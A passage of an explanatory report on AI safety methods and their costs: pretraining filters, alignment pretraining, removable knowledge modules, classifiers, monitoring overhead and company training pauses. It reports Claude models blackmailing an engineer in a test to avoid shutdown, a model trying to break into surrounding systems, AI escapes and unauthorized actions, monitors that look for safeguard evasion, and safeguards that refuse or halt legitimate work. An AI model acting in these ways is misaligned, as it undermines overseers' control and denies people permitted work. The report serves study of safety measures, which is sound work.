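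Oddly, the bad examples worked, perhaps because training on any text about alignment makes a model more attentive to it. The experiment is limited because the team used less synthetic text than Tice and colleagues did when adding it throughout training, and left out the safety training that a real product would receive. The result is still a serious warning, because the effect shrank as the tests more closely resembled real use.

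Anthropic got better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They concluded that safety training, which then consisted mostly of chats, hadn't covered acting as an agent, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining from stories about AI.

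They therefore added a training stage between pretraining and chat training, using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test on a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning and grew.

This conflicts with OpenAI's result less than it may seem to. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic's documents also described one particular character in detail. A reasonable reading is that early training gives later safety training a better starting point but can't replace it. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed its result. Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' study, writes in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that Anthropic gave too little detail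 for replication and didn't test reinforcement learning that rewards behavior at odds with the documents.

Some of Anthropic's best results came from ordinary post-training. The researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the test, and misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained careful ethical reasoning, misbehavior fell to about 3%. They then trained the model on chats in which it advises a person facing a dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, and the model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The content of safety data can evidently matter as much as the stage of training at which developers use it.

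Geodesic is now moving from full pretraining runs to this middle stage, partly because it can use larger models that others have already pretrained. Young, one of its researchers, reports an experiment on Nemotron 120B, a model about 17 times the size of Tice and colleagues'. The model was trained on documents describing AIs that can misbehave in a special mode, marked by a new token, but are otherwise aligned. It learned to misbehave only in that mode. This suggests that such documents can shape the behavior of large models too, but one experiment can't show that the pattern would survive a developer's full training.

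### Where early measures fall short

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well. Filtering therefore protects much less if a model can search the web or read a user's files. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering gave stronger protection than either alone. The combination still failed against attackers who used several methods together.

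This weakness can be useful when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer could give vetted vaccine researchers a database of the missing material and keep it from everyone else.

Some dangerous knowledge can't be cleanly separated from useful knowledge. What helps a virologist make a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and a document-level filter has to keep or remove the whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that this removed as much of the unwanted ability as dropping whole documents did, while weakening other abilities less.

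Another approach keeps the knowledge but stores it where the developer can remove it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), text on a dangerous subject changes only a reserved set of weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a related design with a separate removable module for each subject. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, so a biosecurity lab could get a version that includes virology while the public gets one that doesn't. In tests on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

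Experiments on small models can underestimate or overestimate how well a method will work on larger ones. Rathi and Radford's filter worked better as models grew, and their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. The effect of stories about AI mostly disappeared in OpenAI's larger model. There is therefore better evidence that filtering knowledge will work at larger scales, but even Rathi and Radford's largest model was small by current standards. A frontier model might also infer some of the filtered knowledge from the science it did learn.

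Good pretraining doesn't fully protect a model from bad training later. Models trained on narrowly harmful data, such as risky advice, sometimes start to misbehave more generally, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining*, writes that good examples in pretraining didn't prevent this, though follow-up work has had modestly positive results. Developers also can't rely on screening the later data, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

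### What developers do now

Developers that describe their methods generally combine early and late safety measures. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering the pretraining text and then training a separate copy of the model for safety. A final stage of training combines what that copy learned with the abilities of a second copy, trained for capability.

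"Filtering" can refer to very different work. Beam's filters removed duplicates, sexual material and personal data, and its developers say that filters aimed at individual harms will come later. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. So an outsider who reads that a company filters its data can't tell whether its model lacks any dangerous knowledge.

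### Cost, durability and ease of correction

| | Filtering out dangerous knowledge | Adding or rewriting text to shape behavior | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.8% of training calculations, or about 14% of chip time, for a 6.9-billion-parameter model; may harm neighboring science | Very small if added at the end; can exceed the cost of training if a developer scores and rewrites all the text for a small model; general ability falls by 0 to 4 points | Usually small; a few million tokens of good examples can make a large difference |
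| Durability | High against later training, but fails if someone supplies the information | Good in small models; mixed in larger ones, and probably dependent on later training that pushes the same way | Often weakens after harmless fine-tuning, though better examples and methods go deeper |
| Ease of correction | Hard, because restoring or removing knowledge thoroughly takes a new pretraining run | Easy if added in a late stage, hard if spread throughout | Easiest, because the developer can retrain and replace a hosted model quickly |

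These figures also give an estimate of the compute needed for a late fix, which can be used in the earlier rule about when to build a safeguard. If a developer skips the biology filter and later has to pretrain the model again without that text, the new run takes about 7 times as much chip time as filtering would have, or about 120 times as many calculations. If no harm happens in the meantime, filtering first is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above 14% measured by chip time, or 0.8% measured by calculations. The threshold can be much lower still for weights the developer plans to release and can't recall.

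The same reasoning favors waiting to shape a model's behavior. Anthropic wrote its most effective training examples only after seeing Claude fail, and developers can add such examples late in pretraining or in post-training. But a developer that wants a model never to learn a dangerous subject has to decide that before pretraining starts.

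## What safety measures cost in computing, capability and time

A safety tax is the capability, compute, money or time a developer gives up to adopt a safety measure. If the tax is high, a company may do little for safety even when its leaders care about it, because rivals that skip the same measures will pull ahead. Competition is a much weaker excuse for doing little when the tax is low. Developers have published enough figures to estimate the tax on compute and capability fairly well, but estimates of the delay rely more on models and guesswork.

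### Compute for training and for safeguards

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early measurement of the compute this took. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day. Training it on answers that people had written took 4.9, and reinforcement learning guided by people's preferences took another 60. Together, these two steps used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

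The figure leaves out failed experiments and the pay of about 40 contractors, but the training was good value for the company. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and cost far more to run. To the extent that this was safety training, it brought a net benefit. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, but most of the increase is meant to make models better at reasoning and coding and shouldn't be counted as compute used for safety.

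Safeguards that run alongside a finished model use extra compute on every request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a pair of classifiers, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the model's answer as it is generated. The pair added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced this to about 1%, mainly by screening in two stages. The first stage uses very little compute to check the model's internal activity on all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier.

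OpenAI's monitoring of its own research takes more compute. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though the amount varies a lot by type of work. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks count as inference, but the weight updates that follow don't. If the attempts took 60% of a training run's compute, monitoring them would add about 12% to the run's total.

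| Measure | Extra compute | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training, 2022 | 1.8% | Compute for pretraining GPT-3 |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | Compute for answering requests |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | about 1% | Compute for answering requests |
| OpenAI's research monitoring, 2026 | about 20% | Compute for running the models it monitors |

The difference between OpenAI's 20% overhead and Anthropic's 1% probably comes mostly from what the two systems look for and how much they read, though OpenAI hasn't broken its figure down. Both systems begin with a check of internal activity at every token, which takes little computing. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few dangerous subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's automated investigators read an agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events,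 looking for data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

The developer used as an example throughout has 100 units of compute, with 45 for customers and 5 for safety research. If it ran the 2025 classifiers on all its customer traffic without buying more chips, they would use 8.6 of the 45 units, more than it allocates to safety research. The 2026 version would use less than half a unit. Making a safeguard more efficient can therefore free more compute than the safety researchers have, although the company doesn't have to give them any of it.

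A company also has to decide who pays for safety measures. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for its monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The cost therefore falls on the company's own research, which gives each team a reason to want its work exempted. OpenAI limited exemptions by making monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After August 7, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

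### Ability lost in safety training

Training a model to behave well can make it worse at other things. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax". The training rewarded answers that raters liked, and nothing in it rewarded the model for keeping skills the raters weren't checking.

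The researchers reduced the loss of capability by mixing in some of the original training. While the model practiced following instructions, it also kept predicting ordinary text, so changes that damaged its general knowledge counted against it. This worked better than penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. The model trained this way beat GPT-3 on one test of everyday reasoning but still trailed it on translation and some reading tests. The 60 units of compute include this extra training.

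At first, reasoning models seemed likely to lose much more capability from safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from worked examples. Before safety training, it gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful requests. They trained copies of it on two sets of safety examples, then tested the copies again on mathematics and science.

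| Safety examples | Harmful answers afterwards | Loss of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with extended reasoning | 30.8% | 7.1 percentage points |
| Refusals after a very short thought | 0.8% | 30.9 percentage points |

The safer copy had lost much of its ability to reason, probably because the short examples taught it to stop thinking early. That is fine when the model is refusing a request, but it severely hurts performance on hard mathematics problems. No company would accept a 31-point loss in a product, so if losses this large were typical, they would explain much of why developers hold back on safety.

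Safety training doesn't normally seem to cause a large loss of reasoning ability. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, in which the model reasons about a written safety policy before it answers. Safety scores rose by an average of 40% across four tests, and reasoning ability fell by an average of 1.1% across five. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used simple refusals as training examples but restricted the training to a small adjustment on top of the existing weights. Their models became about as safe as fully retrained ones, with little or no harm to their reasoning.

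These studies used different models and tests, so their results can't be read as a smooth decline from 31 points to zero. They show that the large loss came from a crude way of training rather than from safety itself. The pretraining experiments support this, since a small model lost less general ability when the researchers added stories about well-behaved AI only at the end.

For frontier models the evidence is thinner, because a developer would have to train the same model with and without its safety measures and publish both results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provides weaker evidence by comparing Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, yet in OpenAI's tests it refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. In a simulated test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break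 into the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never tried, and still solved some of the tasks honestly. Safety training may have made Astra less capable than it would otherwise have been, but any loss was too small to prevent a large overall gain.

### Harmless work that safeguards block

A safeguard that blocks requests can make a model less useful even if the model keeps all its ability. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised refusals on real customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 version had a refusal rate of 0.05%. Most of the users who were refused presumably meant no harm.

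OpenAI expects more disruption than this with Astra. It warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and some that don't look related to security. A person using ChatGPT can review a flagged action and let the task continue, but if a business is calling the model from its own software, the task just stops. OpenAI also planned to open Astra's advanced security features to a small group of testers first, so defenders lose the most at first, since they want the model for the same skills that make it dangerous.

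How much a monitor's false alarms disrupt work depends on the length of the task. If a monitor wrongly stops one step in 10,000, a chatbot's user will hardly ever notice, but an agent that takes 2,000 steps to finish a job will be interrupted at least once in about 18% of jobs. Developers increasingly sell agents for long tasks, so a false alarm rate that was acceptable in 2025 may not be acceptable now.

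### OpenAI's pauses

Until 2026, frontier developers had seldom stopped training for safety reasons. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra had critical hacking skills. It first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, and staff then reviewed the other work item by item. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

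OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was delayed longer and was still on hold when the company announced the pause on August 18. Two days later, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quoted Mia Glaese, a safety lead at the company, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal." OpenAI restarted the run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold. Another escape in September led to the further 11-day stop described earlier.

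OpenAI writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gives no figures. The pauses probably lost less computing and research time than two idle weeks would have. Other models used most of the chips freed from Astra-class models in August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its secure environments first, so that work lost the least time. Researchers could also keep designing experiments while one kind of training was paused.

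### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote in October, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the blog Tech Trenches. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company also paused some training late that summer and moved product engineers to security work. The affected teams stopped developing new features, and each had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

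In November, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would start at least six weeks late, in January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his reasoning. He calls the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could use up half of a three-month lead.

The blog Tech Trenches is skeptical of the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pretraining starts, and the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including new models on September 22 and November 9. The blog still accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month, and a false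 statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the news came out. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought, but investors clearly didn't treat the six-week delay as a disaster.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. If releasing its next model six weeks late cost the company a tenth of its revenue for those six weeks, it would lose about $380 million, roughly what it spent on compute for safety research in the whole half-year. The tenth is an assumption. The loss would be much smaller if customers waited for the new model, but could be larger if they moved to a rival and stayed there.

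### How six weeks become two or three days

The AI Futures Project modeled the effect of Anthropic's delay on AI progress and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

The gap arises because Anthropic delayed one training run, not all its research. Its staff can keep improving algorithms, preparing data and training existing models further. They can also use the chips meant for the run to do experiments, then apply the findings when the run starts. The main loss is that researchers get a better assistant six weeks later.

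A simplified example shows roughly how far a delayed model sets research back. Suppose the next model would make AI research 7% faster than the current one does. If it arrives 42 days late, researchers lose 7% of 42 days' work, or 2.9 days, which they can make up in about 2.7 days at the faster pace. If the next model would make research 50% faster, the same delay would lose them 21 days' work, which would take 14 days to make up. Delaying a training run will therefore matter more as AI does more of the research.

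Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research acts directly on this link. The wait has a larger effect in the AI Futures model, provided the company keeps it up the whole time AI is coming to automate AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

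| Wait before each new model does capability research | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock. A 14-day wait can cause a delay of 37 days because it applies to one model after another. Gould and Bostock point out that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind, so the delay isn't much longer. The estimates aren't independent, since they were calculated with the same model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. He also assumes that the longer wait begins in January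 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he admits is generous.

Spending time on safety can therefore be a poor way for a company to slow dangerous capabilities. Anthropic may give up as much as six weeks of its lead and delay those capabilities worldwide by only three days. But Amodei's stated purpose was mainly to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. If the six weeks of work make that model much harder to steal, they could be well worth it even though they barely delay dangerous capabilities.

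### Whether the tax explains low investment

Compute and time are easier to compare once both are in days. Suppose a developer's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and that its progress depends only on the compute it gives to capability research. If it permanently cuts that compute to a fraction *k* of what it would have been, it reaches every level of capability later by

delay = 6 months × log₂(1/*k*)

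Doubling safety's share from Anthropic's 6% to 12% would cut capability compute by about 6.4% and delay progress by about 17 days. Raising safety's share to the one third that Bengio and colleagues asked for would delay progress by about three months. Monitoring that takes 2% of the compute for capability research would delay it by about five days. These estimates are probably too high, because progress also depends on ideas and staff, which the formula doesn't include.

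The result only partly supports the companies' complaints about competition. Losing three months is serious when the leaders are only a few months apart, which helps explain why no frontier company has moved to one third on its own. But seventeen days is much less than Anthropic has just given up voluntarily. A high safety tax therefore explains why developers resist the largest demands, but it doesn't explain well why the share in July was 6% rather than 12%.

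Competition can still make a company worry about a small delay. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. A company that thinks this way will respond to the fear of falling behind, regardless of the measured delay.

Safety delays may shrink American companies' lead over Chinese developers by less than the length of the delay. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. This offsets delays in release more than delays in training, and it doesn't help an American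 company worried about falling behind another American company.

### Whether the tax is falling

For any fixed task, safety measures have tended to use less compute and reduce capability less over time. Anthropic's classifiers went from 23.7% of the compute for answering requests to about 1% within a year or so, while refusing fewer requests. In the months after *Safety Tax* appeared, researchers found ways to make reasoning models safer with hardly any loss of reasoning ability. In both cases the early methods were less efficient, as is usual in engineering.

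The total burden of safety measures can still rise, because the task changes. OpenAI now monitors far more of its own work than before, since its models can do more damage. Developers lost almost no time to safety measures in 2023, when a model that misbehaved in testing could do little harm, but in 2026 they lost time repeatedly. Better containment should make some future pauses unnecessary, but each large step in capability may require a new kind of preparation that nobody has yet made efficient.

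Published figures probably also understate what thorough safety would require, because they come from measures that developers had the resources to adopt. Nobody has published how much computing it would take to monitor every action of every agent with a model as capable as the agent, or how long releases would be delayed if developers held each model back until outside testers were satisfied. Both the computing and the delay might be very large.

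Time is the only part of the safety tax that developers could reduce without technical progress, by all waiting together. If a law required every frontier developer in the country to wait the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, each would keep roughly the same position relative to the others, though customers would still wait longer for better models.
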